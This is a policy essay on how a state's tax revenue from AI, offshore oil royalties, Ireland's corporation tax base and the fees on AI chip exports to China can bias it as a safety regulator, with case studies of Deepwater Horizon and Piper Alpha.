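The invented developer from the earlier examples has revenue of $40 billion and a profit of $12 billion. Suppose investors have put $50 billion into it and need a 10% return, so that $5 billion of the profit is a normal return and $7 billion is excess. The table shows how three events would change the state's yearly receipts. In the third, an entrant takes a quarter of the developer's sales and charges $8 billion for services that used to cost $10 billion. This time the customers are households, and the entrant earns no more than a normal return.

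| Tax | A testing rule delays releases | A testing rule only adds $1 billion of costs | An entrant undercuts the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit tax of 21% | −$0.84 billion | −$0.21 billion | −$0.42 billion |
| Extra 40% on excess profits | −$1.60 billion | −$0.40 billion | −$1.20 billion |
| Tax of 3% on AI revenue | −$0.12 billion | None | −$0.06 billion |
| Fixed charge per token, raising the same $1.2 billion at the start | −$0.12 billion | None | None, or a gain if lower prices increase use |

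The excess-profits tax creates the largest exposure in every column, and a state would normally collect it on top of the ordinary profit tax. Economists like it because it does not change investors' decisions. For a regulator, it may be the worst of the four. Profit above a normal return often comes from weak competition, so a government that takes 61% of that profit loses much of its revenue from the tax when an entrant forces prices down.

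A state with an ordinary profit tax also gains from high margins when the customers are households or foreigners, because it taxes the seller's margin but not the buyers' savings. It has a reason to keep foreign models out, too. If the entrant in the table were a Chinese company that paid no tax in the country, the state would lose $0.63 billion in profit tax revenue instead of $0.42 billion. A token tax based on the user's location would still apply to the Chinese company, so the loss under that tax would stay at $0.06 billion.

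A state with a token tax has more reason to want cheap AI if it charges a fixed amount per token than if it taxes a percentage of revenue. Suppose the price of tokens halves and use doubles. Revenue is unchanged, so a 3% tax on revenue raises the same amount, but a fixed charge per token raises twice as much. A state with a fixed charge would welcome price competition, since it would care mainly about volume. It would have reason to oppose a rule requiring AI agents to stop and ask a person for approval, because agents that run without interruption use more tokens. If the charge also covered tokens that developers use internally, it would raise the cost of having one model check another's work for signs of danger.

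A developer owes a tax on computing power whether or not it releases the model, so the state loses no revenue directly when a testing rule delays a launch. But a limit on the computing power used to train a model would cut receipts at once. The state would also collect more from every new data centre, which gives it a reason to grant building permits quickly.

Like a royalty, a token tax gives the state a reason to favour rapid growth in AI use. Gordon and Patel point out that an AI tax cannot both slow AI sharply and raise a lot of money, because a large fall in use leaves less to tax. Casar's bill would spend the receipts on a new agency, the Work Protection Administration, which would create jobs in areas such as house building and child care. Once the tax is paying for thousands of jobs, a government that wanted to restrain AI would have to find another way to fund them.

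Existing taxes on wages sometimes give the state a reason to be cautious about AI. Suppose a worker earns $100,000, on which the state collects $30,000, and an employer replaces the worker with $20,000 of AI services. The employer's profit rises by $80,000, and a 21% tax on it raises $16,800. A 3% tax on the AI services adds $600. If the worker finds no other job, the state is $12,600 worse off before it pays any benefits. Faster growth could outweigh such losses. Gordon and Patel cite a model by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which AI reduces projected US federal debt by 39 to 49 percentage points of national income after three decades. The reduction is largest when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to a wealthy few. So a treasury could have a reason to favour fast deployment even if Congress never passed an AI tax.

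A broad consumption tax gives the state the least reason to favour particular companies. In the entrant example, households spend the $2 billion they save on other goods that carry the same tax. Receipts fall only if the developers' shareholders, who are $2 billion poorer, spend less at home. Because VAT applies to imports too, a foreign developer's sales to households raise as much VAT as a domestic developer's. Like any tax on the whole economy, a consumption tax also gives the state a financial reason to prevent costly accidents.

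### Ireland's largest taxpayers

Ireland shows how an ordinary profit tax can tie a state's revenue to particular companies. Its standard rate is 12.5%, and a top-up now brings large multinationals to 15%. According to Revenue's *Corporation Tax* (2026), the tax authority's yearly report, Ireland collected €32.9 billion in corporation tax in 2025, excluding money from a court ruling against Apple. In November 2026 alone it collected a record €10.8 billion, which The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) linked to unexpectedly strong earnings in the technology sector.

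A few companies pay most of Ireland's corporation tax. The Fiscal Council (2026), the country's budget watchdog, found that the ten largest groups paid 59% of it in 2024, up from 32% in 2008. Revenue's 2025 statistics, reported by Finance Dublin, show that the top ten companies paid 56% and all foreign-owned multinationals paid 87%. Three groups paid 43% in 2025, according to *Fiscal warning* (Turner, 2026). Apple, Microsoft and the drug maker Eli Lilly paid the most in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (2026). Subsidiaries' tax payments are not public, so the names and company figures are estimates, which the Fiscal Council itself calls crude.

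Corporation tax brings in about three in ten euros that the Irish government collects, according to the broadcaster RTÉ. Three corporate groups therefore pay roughly one euro in eight through this tax alone. Most of these companies' customers live abroad, so Ireland collects tax on the profits from high prices and gains almost nothing when competition lowers them.

Ireland's behaviour towards Apple suggests how strong the tie is. In August 2016 the European Commission ruled that Ireland had given Apple illegal tax advantages and ordered it to recover up to €13 billion, nearly twice the roughly €7 billion of corporation tax Ireland collected from all companies that year. The government appealed alongside Apple. It won in 2020 but lost in the EU's highest court in September 2024, and the money then entered the budget, €10.9 billion of it in 2024 and €1.7 billion in 2025. A government that cared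 only about its next budget would have taken the money in 2016. Appealing makes more financial sense if Ireland was protecting future receipts, because companies that came for predictable taxes might have left. The government gave a different reason, that its tax authority had applied Irish law correctly and that the Commission had no right to rewrite national tax decisions.

The record of the Irish Data Protection Commission is more mixed. Under the EU's privacy law, in force since 2018, the regulator in the country of a company's European headquarters leads most investigations of it. For Apple, Meta, TikTok and Microsoft, that country is Ireland. OpenAI and Anthropic also serve European users through Irish companies. Privacy campaigners have long accused the Irish regulator of being slow. The Austrian lawyer Max Schrems complained about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States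 in 2013, and the final decision came in May 2023. It included a €1.2 billion fine for Meta, Facebook's owner, then the largest under the law. The Irish regulator had proposed no fine, but the board of European privacy regulators ordered it to impose one. For WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, the Irish regulator proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, and the final fine was €225 million after the board intervened.

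On the other hand, the Commission fined TikTok €345 million in 2023 and €530 million in 2025. In 2024 it fined LinkedIn €310 million, although LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, one of Ireland's largest taxpayers. A regulator that only protected the tax base would not have done so. Fines also go to the Irish state, so the direct financial incentive is to fine heavily. If financial concerns did slow the Commission down, the more likely reason was fear that companies would leave Ireland.

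The Irish case cannot separate the effect of tax revenue from the effect of the country's other ties to the same companies. They employ many people and build offices and data centres, so a government that collected no corporation tax would still want to keep them. The budget watchdog found that multinationals in three sectors supply almost €3 of every €10 that the state collects in tax and social insurance, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s reliance on multinationals extends ‘far beyond’ corporation tax, warns watchdog* (2026). Much of that depends on their payrolls. Slow decisions can also come from a small staff, careful legal procedure and companies that fight every step in court. There are too few cases to tell whether the Commission treats Ireland's largest taxpayers more gently than companies that employ as many people but pay less tax.

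### Few taxpayers or many

Experts who reviewed the American proposals mostly asked for a neutral tax code, one that treats AI like any other business, according to Leddy, a reporter at Thomson Reuters. But a neutral code does not make a government neutral towards its taxpayers. Suppose two countries both charge 15% on profits and collect €14 billion. In one, 14,000 companies pay €1 million each. In the other, an extreme version of Ireland, three groups pay about €4.7 billion each. If a strict rule drives one company away, the first country loses €1 million, while the second loses a third of its receipts. Even a 10% chance that one of the three leaves costs the second country an expected €470 million or so a year, more than most fines on a technology company would bring in.

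As the last section explained, a profit tax is financially much like a block of non-voting shares, but it is worse in one respect. If a company moves its headquarters or its profits to Luxembourg, shares in it keep their value, while a claim based on local profits ends. Threatening to leave therefore gives a company leverage over a tax collector that it doesn't have over a shareholder.

Taxes on AI use could create the same dependence, because a handful of developers make most of the sales. Casar's tax would fall on large AI companies, and if the jobs programme grew, their payments would become hard to replace. If the tax were charged where users live, a developer could not escape it by moving. It could still threaten to withdraw its product, and that threat would be more believable in a country of five million people than in the United States. Gamage's plan to divide profits by the location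 of customers would work similarly. Under that plan, Ireland would lose most of its corporation tax revenue and much of its financial reason to go easy on the companies that pay it.

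## Oil royalties and the agencies that also set safety rules

Governments have collected royalties on oil for more than a century, often while writing the safety rules for the same wells. A royalty gives a government money but no vote in the company, so oil is useful for studying how money alone affects a regulator. From 1982 to 2010, a single US agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), leased the seabed to oil companies, collected what they owed and regulated their drilling. It had a dual mandate, meaning a duty both to promote or profit from an industry and to regulate it.

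### How an oil royalty works

The federal government owns the oil under the outer continental shelf, the seabed that starts a few miles off the coast, and auctions the right to drill there block by block. The winner pays a cash bonus, then a small yearly rent and, once oil flows, a royalty on the value of the output. In March 2008 BP paid about $34 million for the block where it would drill the Macondo well, with a royalty rate of 18.75%. The legal minimum was then 12.5%. Congress raised it to 16⅔% in 2022 and returned it to 12.5% in 2025.

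A company owes royalties on each lease separately. If it finds nothing on nine leases and strikes oil on the tenth, it owes the full royalty on the tenth, whereas a profit tax would let it deduct the cost of the nine failures. It also cannot deduct the cost of drilling or safety equipment.

Suppose a platform produces 20,000 barrels a day and sells them at $70 each. Sales are $1.4 million a day, of which the state takes $262,500.

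| Event | Effect on the operator | Effect on the royalty |
|---|---|---|
| The operator buys $10 million of extra safety equipment | Loses $10 million | None |
| An inspector closes the platform for ten days | $11.4 million of revenue arrives later | $2.6 million arrives later |
| The operator raises output by 10% | Gains $41.5 million a year, before costs | Rises by $9.6 million a year |

As with AI, an oil royalty alone gives the state a reason to prefer costly equipment to closures. It also gives the state a reason to want drilling to start early, because at 4% interest, $100 million received in ten years is worth only $68 million today.

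Safety costs do reduce royalty revenue when a field is close to unprofitable. If a barrel sells for $70 and costs $54 to produce, the operator keeps $56.88 after the royalty and continues producing. A rule that adds $4 a barrel turns the profit into a loss, so the operator shuts the field and the state loses its $13.12 a barrel. Congress has sometimes waived royalties to keep such projects going. A 1995 law exempted new leases in the deepest water from royalties on up to 87.5 million barrels.

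Bonuses are more sensitive to safety rules than royalties are. If bidders expect a block to earn $100 million after royalties and all other costs, competition pushes the winning bid towards $100 million. A rule that adds $10 million of costs pushes the bid towards $90 million, so the state bears nearly the whole cost of a rule it announces before the auction. If the state introduces the same rule after selling the lease, it has already collected the bonus, and the operator bears the cost.

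### One agency, three jobs

The Interior Department, which manages federal land and seabed, created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 largely to collect lease revenue properly. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, the head of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, recalled that the US Geological Survey had done the job before and could not manage it. In the 2008 fiscal year, MMS paid out a record $23 billion from onshore and offshore leases, much of it from the bonuses companies paid to win them. That was just under 1% of federal receipts, but it made the agency one of the government's largest sources of income other than taxes. Under a 2006 law, four Gulf states also received part of the money from some offshore leases.

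MMS did not keep this income. Congress set its budget, which did not rise in step with drilling. After the 2010 disaster, the OCS Safety Oversight Board, a panel of senior Interior officials, reviewed the agency's work. Its *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010) cites a 2007 consultants' study which found that offshore leasing had grown by 200% and oil production by 185% since 1982, while staffing had fallen by 36% since 1983. In the Gulf of Mexico, 55 inspectors covered about 3,000 facilities, or one for every 54. On the Pacific coast, five inspectors covered 23 facilities.

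Doubling the number of Gulf inspectors, at an assumed $200,000 each, would have cost $11 million a year, about 0.05% of the 2008 revenue. A government trying to protect its oil income over decades would have found this worth paying, since a serious accident can stop drilling altogether. The shortage of inspectors is therefore consistent with a government that welcomed the receipts each year and gave little thought to the risk behind them, not with one that carefully maximised revenue.

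The panel's interviews and surveys show what inspectors faced on the platforms:

- Most of those interviewed said companies pressed them to report fewer violations. Workers made remarks such as "there goes my bonus".
- Almost half of those surveyed did not believe they had received enough training, and some relied on company staff to explain the equipment.
- 42% thought headquarters gave them too little direction and support.
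- One inspector arrived at a platform to find that the company had flown in his brother as its compliance officer.

Fines were too small to deter operators. The maximum was $35,000 per violation per day, while many operators spent between $500,000 and $1 million a day running a facility. In 2009 inspectors issued 2,298 violation notices in the Gulf, and the agency referred only 87 for a fine. It collected $919,000 in fines that year. The Safety Oversight Board concluded that an order to stop production was often the most effective penalty, but it is also the only one that delays royalties. Any concern about revenue did not stop Gulf inspectors from using it, since they shut down whole facilities 121 times that year.

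### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP had hired from Transocean, lost control of the Macondo well under 5,000 feet of water. Gas reached the rig and exploded. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf.

President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to find the causes. Its report, *Deep Water* (January 2011), traced the blowout itself to mistakes by BP, Transocean and Halliburton, the contractor that cemented the well, and then examined the government's role. As one example, a passage reprinted in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011) describes a test in which a crew lowers the pressure inside a well before leaving it, to check that the cement holds back the oil and gas. The Macondo crew misread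 this test, and MMS had no rule that required it or explained how to do it.

MMS had tried to write stricter rules. Under several administrations, it proposed requiring each company to manage all its own and its contractors' activities under a documented safety system. The industry objected, and the requirement came only after the disaster. MMS also wanted companies to report more data on accidents and warning signs, such as uncontrolled releases of gas. It abandoned the plan when the White House budget office agreed with the industry that compliance would cost too much.

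The National Commission blamed these failures partly on the agency's conflicting duties. The law told MMS both to develop offshore oil quickly and to protect people and the environment. Over the years, politicians who wanted lease revenue and companies that wanted faster permits pushed the agency towards rapid development. Bob Graham, a former Florida senator who co-chaired the commission, spoke of revenue trumping safety, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

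The way royalties work supports this account only in part. It explains the pressure for quick permits and frequent auctions, which bring in revenue sooner, but not the rejection of the safety rules. Reports and management systems cost companies money without reducing oil production, so the royalty on existing leases would not have changed. Future bonuses might have been slightly lower, and companies would have deducted the cost from their taxable profits, but the objection that prevailed was about the companies' costs.

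The industry also blocked changes to how MMS valued oil when calculating royalties. A government that put revenue first would have fought hard for those changes. So in at least some cases the agency gave in to companies in ways that hurt both safety and federal revenue, which points to the industry's influence more than to the government's desire for money.

### Carrigan's objection

Ken Salazar, the Interior Secretary in 2010, justified breaking up the Minerals Management Service (MMS) by pointing to its conflicting missions. Participants in a seminar described in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) asked whether the Deepwater Horizon spill would have been less likely if another agency had collected the money. Christopher Carrigan makes the fullest case for doubt in *Structured to Fail?* (2017). Using statistics on many agencies, a detailed history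 of MMS and a theoretical model, he concludes that combining competing missions in one regulator is sometimes better than separating them.

He begins his history by noting that MMS already separated its functions internally. Revenue staff worked mainly near Denver, while the staff who handled offshore leases and inspections worked mostly around the Gulf. Platform inspectors had no royalty targets to meet. The National Commission acknowledged the two divisions but thought that combining such different duties in one agency still confused its goals.

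In Carrigan's account, MMS favoured production because elected politicians did. High fuel prices had made offshore drilling popular, and three weeks before the explosion Obama announced plans to open new areas to it. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan observes that politicians were again looking for ways to encourage exploration even before engineers capped the well. He also shows that officials had debated reorganising oil management long before the spill, but their proposals would have streamlined or merged its functions. The blog post *Why Agencies Fail* similarly concludes that by issuing the Macondo permits quickly, MMS did what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected.

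The statistical part compares federal programmes using scores the White House budget office gave them in the 2000s. Agencies that combined regulation with other missions scored worse on average, which seems to support the break-up. But in a later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan argues that combining missions does most harm when the second mission conflicts with a particular programme's targets. Many agencies balance several priorities without such a conflict. Carrigan and Poole (2015) add that mixed missions can blur an agency's goals and weaken its staff's motivation, but can also let staff share information and avoid duplicated work. In offshore drilling, for example, the geologists who value a block before an auction may know about a high-pressure layer that the engineers reviewing the well plan need to hear about.

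Both sides' evidence has limits. The National Commission documented the pressure on MMS, but one agency's history cannot show what a separate safety regulator would have done under the same presidents and Congress. Carrigan's comparison covers far more agencies, but its scores measure how well the budget office thought a programme was run, and accidents as rare as Macondo hardly affect them. The budget office also sided with the industry against accident reporting. The government also did not assign missions to agencies at random, so the low scores may come from the difficulty of the jobs.

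The comparison also groups agencies by their duties, not by how much money they bring in. The 1995 royalty exemption would allow a more direct test of fiscal exposure. For some years, leases that paid no royalty lay near leases that paid in full, and MMS policed both. If the royalty made MMS lenient, operators on the paying leases should have faced fewer closures for similar violations.

The two accounts agree more than their conclusions suggest. In its passage on regulatory failure, the commission warns against blaming MMS alone, and the full report describes how companies, members of Congress and several administrations resisted stricter oversight or failed to fund it. Michael Bromwich, who ran the agency after the spill, cited both its structure and its lack of resources as problems in a speech on the website of the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). Some MMS offices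 had broken ethics rules, but the chief counsel's team found no evidence that this contributed to the blowout, according to a passage on the blog Bud's Offshore Energy.

Carrigan is probably right that the combined mandate was not the main cause. The lease revenue went to the Treasury and the Gulf states, so the president and Congress had the fiscal stake, and they also controlled the agency's budget and could block its rules. Moving the revenue clerks to another office would not have changed that stake.

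### The break-up and the 2026 merger

In 2010 the Interior Department moved MMS's revenue collection to a new Office of Natural Resources Revenue. In 2011 it split the rest of the agency into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing and environmental reviews, and BSEE, which handled safety and enforcement. The National Commission welcomed the plan but thought it did too little to protect safety from pressure for production and revenue. It wanted an independent safety agency within the department.

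Later changes to the rules for controlling wells are a rough test of this structure. BSEE tightened the rules in 2016 and loosened them in 2019 under a new president, Donald Trump, although its legal duties and its separation from the leasing staff had not changed. The bureau still answered to the Interior Secretary, who also wanted more drilling, so the reversal is weak evidence of how a truly independent regulator would behave.

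On July 10, 2026, the Interior Department merged its leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, kept revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest. The department argued that the two bureaus had duplicated management and computer systems, and that the root causes of the 2010 disaster were mainly operational failures by companies, not the organisation of MMS. The commission also blamed the companies for the blowout, but it found that mixed duties had weakened the regulator. The order does not mention this finding.

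Democrats and environmentalists objected that the merger reversed a central reform (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). Two days before the order, leading Democrats had asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, to examine whether the merger would weaken oversight (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026).

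The new agency's first weeks gave the critics more to worry about. On August 3 the department, acting through the agency, proposed looser rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. Oil & Gas Online's *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule* presents the proposal as part of the president's push for more American energy. Later that month the agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, resigned to join Halliburton (Patteson 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*).

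But the Arctic proposal was the Trump administration's second attempt to relax those requirements, according to *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* (Anchondo, 2026). The first came in 2020, when leasing and safety were still in separate bureaus, so the idea did not come from the merger. A change of president again explains more than how the agencies are organised. The merger may matter more in daily work, for example when an engineer wants to hold up a permit that a leasing manager wants to issue, but it is too recent to tell.

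### Piper Alpha

Britain's Department of Energy had a similar dual mandate in the 1980s. It licensed North Sea fields, promoted production, received royalties and oversaw safety on the platforms. Oil and gas brought in about 8% of all government receipts at their peak in the mid-1980s, a far larger share than American oil leases ever provided in the MMS years.

A government committee had considered the arrangement in 1980 and recommended keeping offshore safety in the department. Two members from the trade unions dissented. The majority reasoned, much as Carrigan did, that the department's engineers knew the industry and a second regulator would have to build up that knowledge.

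On July 6, 1988, a night crew on Occidental Petroleum's Piper Alpha platform started a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve. Gas leaked and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms fed the fire by continuing to pump oil into the connected pipelines after the first explosion. The disaster killed 167 people. An inspector from the UK Department of Energy had visited the platform weeks before.

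Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990 that the department's inspections were "superficial to the point of being of little use" as a test of safety. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. In April 1991 it moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, which already regulated factories and chemical plants and had no part in licensing or revenue.

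Britain also began requiring each operator to submit a safety case, a documented argument that it had identified the main hazards on an installation and brought them under control. The installation could not operate until the regulator accepted the safety case. Twenty years later, the National Commission urged the United States to develop a similar approach. It noted that the United States had the highest reported rate of offshore deaths among its international peers but the lowest reported rate of injuries, which suggests that companies were failing to report many injuries.

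Piper Alpha is weaker evidence for separation than it first appears. Cullen recommended moving offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive largely because of its experience with major hazards and its more modern approach to regulation. Inspections were still poor in 1988, even though lower oil prices had cut petroleum's share of government receipts to roughly 2%. Britain also changed the regulator and the rules at almost the same time, so either could explain any later improvement in safety. The British case does show that a regulator from outside the industry can take over a highly technical field, which the 1980 committee had doubted. Norway also assigns safety regulation and revenue collection to different bodies.

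### From oil to AI

Oil left in the ground can be sold next year. If a rule postpones $4 billion of oil sales by a year, a state with a 5% royalty still receives its $200 million, and at 4% interest the wait costs it about $8 million. If the rule instead delays $4 billion of AI sales and the customers move to a rival for good, the state loses the whole $200 million, about 26 times as much. The AI model also loses value during the delay because competitors release better ones.

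The pressure on an AI regulator could therefore be much stronger than anything MMS faced, even with the same royalty rate, depending on where customers go. The state loses nothing if they move to another company that pays the royalty, and a rule that delays every developer equally costs it far less than a rule that delays one. The state is most exposed to foreign rivals that neither the rule nor the royalty covers. Officials who want to relax a rule can then argue that a delay would give another country the lead. The oil industry could argue that strict rules would send investment abroad, but it could not argue that a rival would pump the oil from under the Gulf.

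Oil also differs from AI because the public owns the seabed. The National Commission could therefore describe drilling there as a privilege that companies must earn, and it recommended that bidders in risky areas first prove their competence. An AI developer needs no lease to train a model, so a government that wants the same control has to create a licence by law or attach conditions to something it supplies, such as land or a public contract.

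AI regulators face much the same shortage of expertise as MMS did. MMS inspectors asked oil companies to explain their equipment, and the agency looked for new inspectors who had already worked in the industry. AI developers know far more about their unreleased models than any official does, and they can pay much higher salaries than the government can. A royalty would not cause this shortage, but it could help fix it if a law reserved part of the income for inspectors. MMS had no such guarantee, although it collected billions.

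Long periods without a major accident also weaken a regulator. The Safety Oversight Board wrote that the spill challenged a general belief, held for 40 years, that offshore drilling was safe under existing rules. A regulator that collects royalties every month may see a disaster only once in a generation, so each quiet year makes another inspector look less necessary. An AI regulator would have a much shorter record to judge from, and new models may fail in ways that earlier ones did not.

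BP could pay for much of the damage from the spill, and has spent more than $60 billion on clean-up, fines and compensation. An AI developer with heavy losses and few assets could not pay that much, so its government would have to cover much of the damage. A few years of royalties would fall far short of the cost.

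## Shares of sales: AI chip exports and the tobacco settlement

Oil companies pay royalties for a resource that the state owns and usually wants them to extract. Governments also take a share of sales of products they restrict. Since 2025 the United States has charged companies for permission to sell AI chips to China, and since 1998 most American states have received payments that depend on how many cigarettes smokers buy. In both cases, a government that considers a product dangerous earns more when companies sell more of it.

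### From 15% to 25%

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker version of its best AI chips, to comply with US limits on exports to China. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On August 10, Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from Chinese sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to get export licences.

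The legal basis for this royalty was unclear, according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025). Later that month Nvidia's finance chief said the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation requiring it, Fortune (2025) reported. The royalty cannot have raised much, because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025. A 15% share of that would be about $7.5 million.

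In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress under oath on December 1, 2026, that Trump began at 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump then decided on 25%, according to Cameron (2026), *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. The House Select Committee on the CCP released the transcript three days later.

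This time the government gave the charge a legal form, a 25% tariff. Nvidia brings the chips from a manufacturer in Taiwan to the United States on their way to China, and the government collects the tariff on entry. A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 requires that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips and that the Chinese buyer have procedures for screening its own customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Trump imposed the tariff on January 14 under Section 232, a 1962 law that lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* explains that the tariff exempts chips for a broad range of domestic uses.

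### What a licence is worth

The charge more than doubles what the government earns from each licensed chip. This assumes that an H200 sells for $30,000 and costs $7,500 to make, roughly Nvidia's usual margin, and that Nvidia pays 21% tax on its profit after the charge.

| Decision | Government receives per chip | Nvidia keeps per chip |
|---|---|---|
| No licence | Nothing | Nothing |
| Licence without a charge | $4,725 | $17,775 |
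| Licence with a 15% charge | $8,280 | $14,220 |
| Licence with a 25% charge | $10,650 | $11,850 |
| Licence with a 50% charge | $16,575 | $5,925 |

Nvidia would have gained from a licence even at Trump's opening demand of 50%, so the final rate depended on bargaining. The table also shows that the same chip earns the government $4,725 if an American company buys it and $10,650 if a Chinese one does, because the tariff exempts domestic use. When Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, the charge gives the treasury a reason to prefer the Chinese customer. The January rule limits this incentive by capping Chinese sales at half the volume sold to American customers.

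For months the US government had almost nothing to collect. In July 2026 a senior Commerce official told Congress that exports of H200s had been "minimal" (The Standard, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the Chinese government had since begun admitting the chips case by case but required buyers to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. The first shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $89 billion (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

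Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October. The best estimate of the money raised comes from *Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal* (Taylor, 2026), written by a former Trump administration official who is now a critic. Customs statistics showed $955 million in tariffs assessed on this class of chips through early November, and Taylor attributes $600 million to $820 million of that to Nvidia's disclosed sales. The rest may come from AMD or from imports with no link to China. Taylor found no official account of the money.

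The licences already granted could bring in several times as much. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000, including nearly 580,000 H200s. If the H200s sold for $30,000 each, the government would collect about $4.4 billion on them. That is less than a tenth of 1% of federal receipts, a far smaller share than offshore oil provided in 2008. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", so much of this revenue may never arrive.

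### An export tax by another name

The US Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The Supreme Court allows fees that pay for a service to exporters, but the fee must match the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the court unanimously struck down a harbour charge on exports because the government based it on the cargo's value, which is a poor measure of how much a ship uses the harbour. A charge of 25% of a chip's value has the same weakness, since a security test costs the same whatever the chip sells for. The 2018 law on export controls also bars the Commerce Department from charging fees for licence applications.

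Collecting the money as an import tariff is an attempt to avoid both problems. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on Congress's two tax-writing committees, called the arrangement "an unconstitutional export tax system" in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). They told the Commerce Department on November 12, 2026 that they were opening an investigation.

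The details of the tariff support them. Importers can normally reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules this out, according to EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026). Unlike ordinary tariffs, this one covers chips that are not intended for use in the country. The government's best reply is that the chips are foreign goods, that the duty is due before export, and that Congress gave presidents wide powers over imports. Huang told Congress, "It is not a revenue share, and it's not an agreement", and described the charge as a regulation.

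A court may not settle the question soon. The company that pays a tax usually has the best right to challenge it, but a company that negotiates a charge in return for a permit is unlikely to. If Nvidia sued, it would be attacking the condition on which it gets its licences. In August 2025 it warned investors that a revenue share could bring lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay. By December 2026 it was paying, and Huang told Congress that the chance to sell in China was "a big gift".

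### Did the money change the security decision?

The administration decided to allow H20 sales about a month before anyone reported a charge. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in July 2025 that selling China older chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology, and Trump called the H20 "obsolete". The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which studies competition with China, objected on July 18 that the Chinese company Tencent had reportedly used H20s to train a large AI model. Both the policy argument for the sales and the security objection to them therefore came before the charge was publicly discussed. But Nvidia had still not shipped any H20s when the 15% charge became public, and the payment was reportedly meant to secure the licences.

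The government announced its permission to export the H200 and the payment for it together. Hours earlier, the Justice Department had announced a crackdown on a network smuggling the same chips to China, as senators pointed out in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). A White House spokesman replied that smuggled chips go to unknown buyers, while licensed chips go to designated users after an inspection (*Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China*). This is a fair reason to prefer legal sales to smuggling, but it does not explain why the government no longer thought it too risky for known Chinese companies to own the chips. The approved buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which the US military lists as Chinese military companies.

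Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China would "supercharge" the country's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Geoff Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had objected more generally to the 15% charge in *Nvidia, AMD Forced to Pay US 15% of China AI Chip Sales*. He argued that if chip sales endanger national security, the government should not allow them at any price, and if they do not, it has no reason to charge.

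Gertz's argument leaves out sales that carry some risk but also some benefit. A government might reasonably charge for those, much as it taxes pollution, if the charge reflected the harm. Nothing public suggests that the charge on chip exports did. Trump and Huang haggled over a share of sales, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the original 15% would help pay down the national debt, according to Zafar's *Trump Administration Will Use NVIDIA’s 15% China H20 GPU Sales Tax*.

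On the other hand, the administration has turned down much larger sums, which a government interested only in revenue would have accepted. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are more advanced than the H200, and Huang told Congress that the company would "of course comply" with a 25% charge on them. He put the Chinese market that Nvidia had left behind at about $100 billion a year, so the government's cut could reach $25 billion a year. By December 2026, the administration had not allowed Blackwell sales to China, and it had approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell, although some requests may still be pending.

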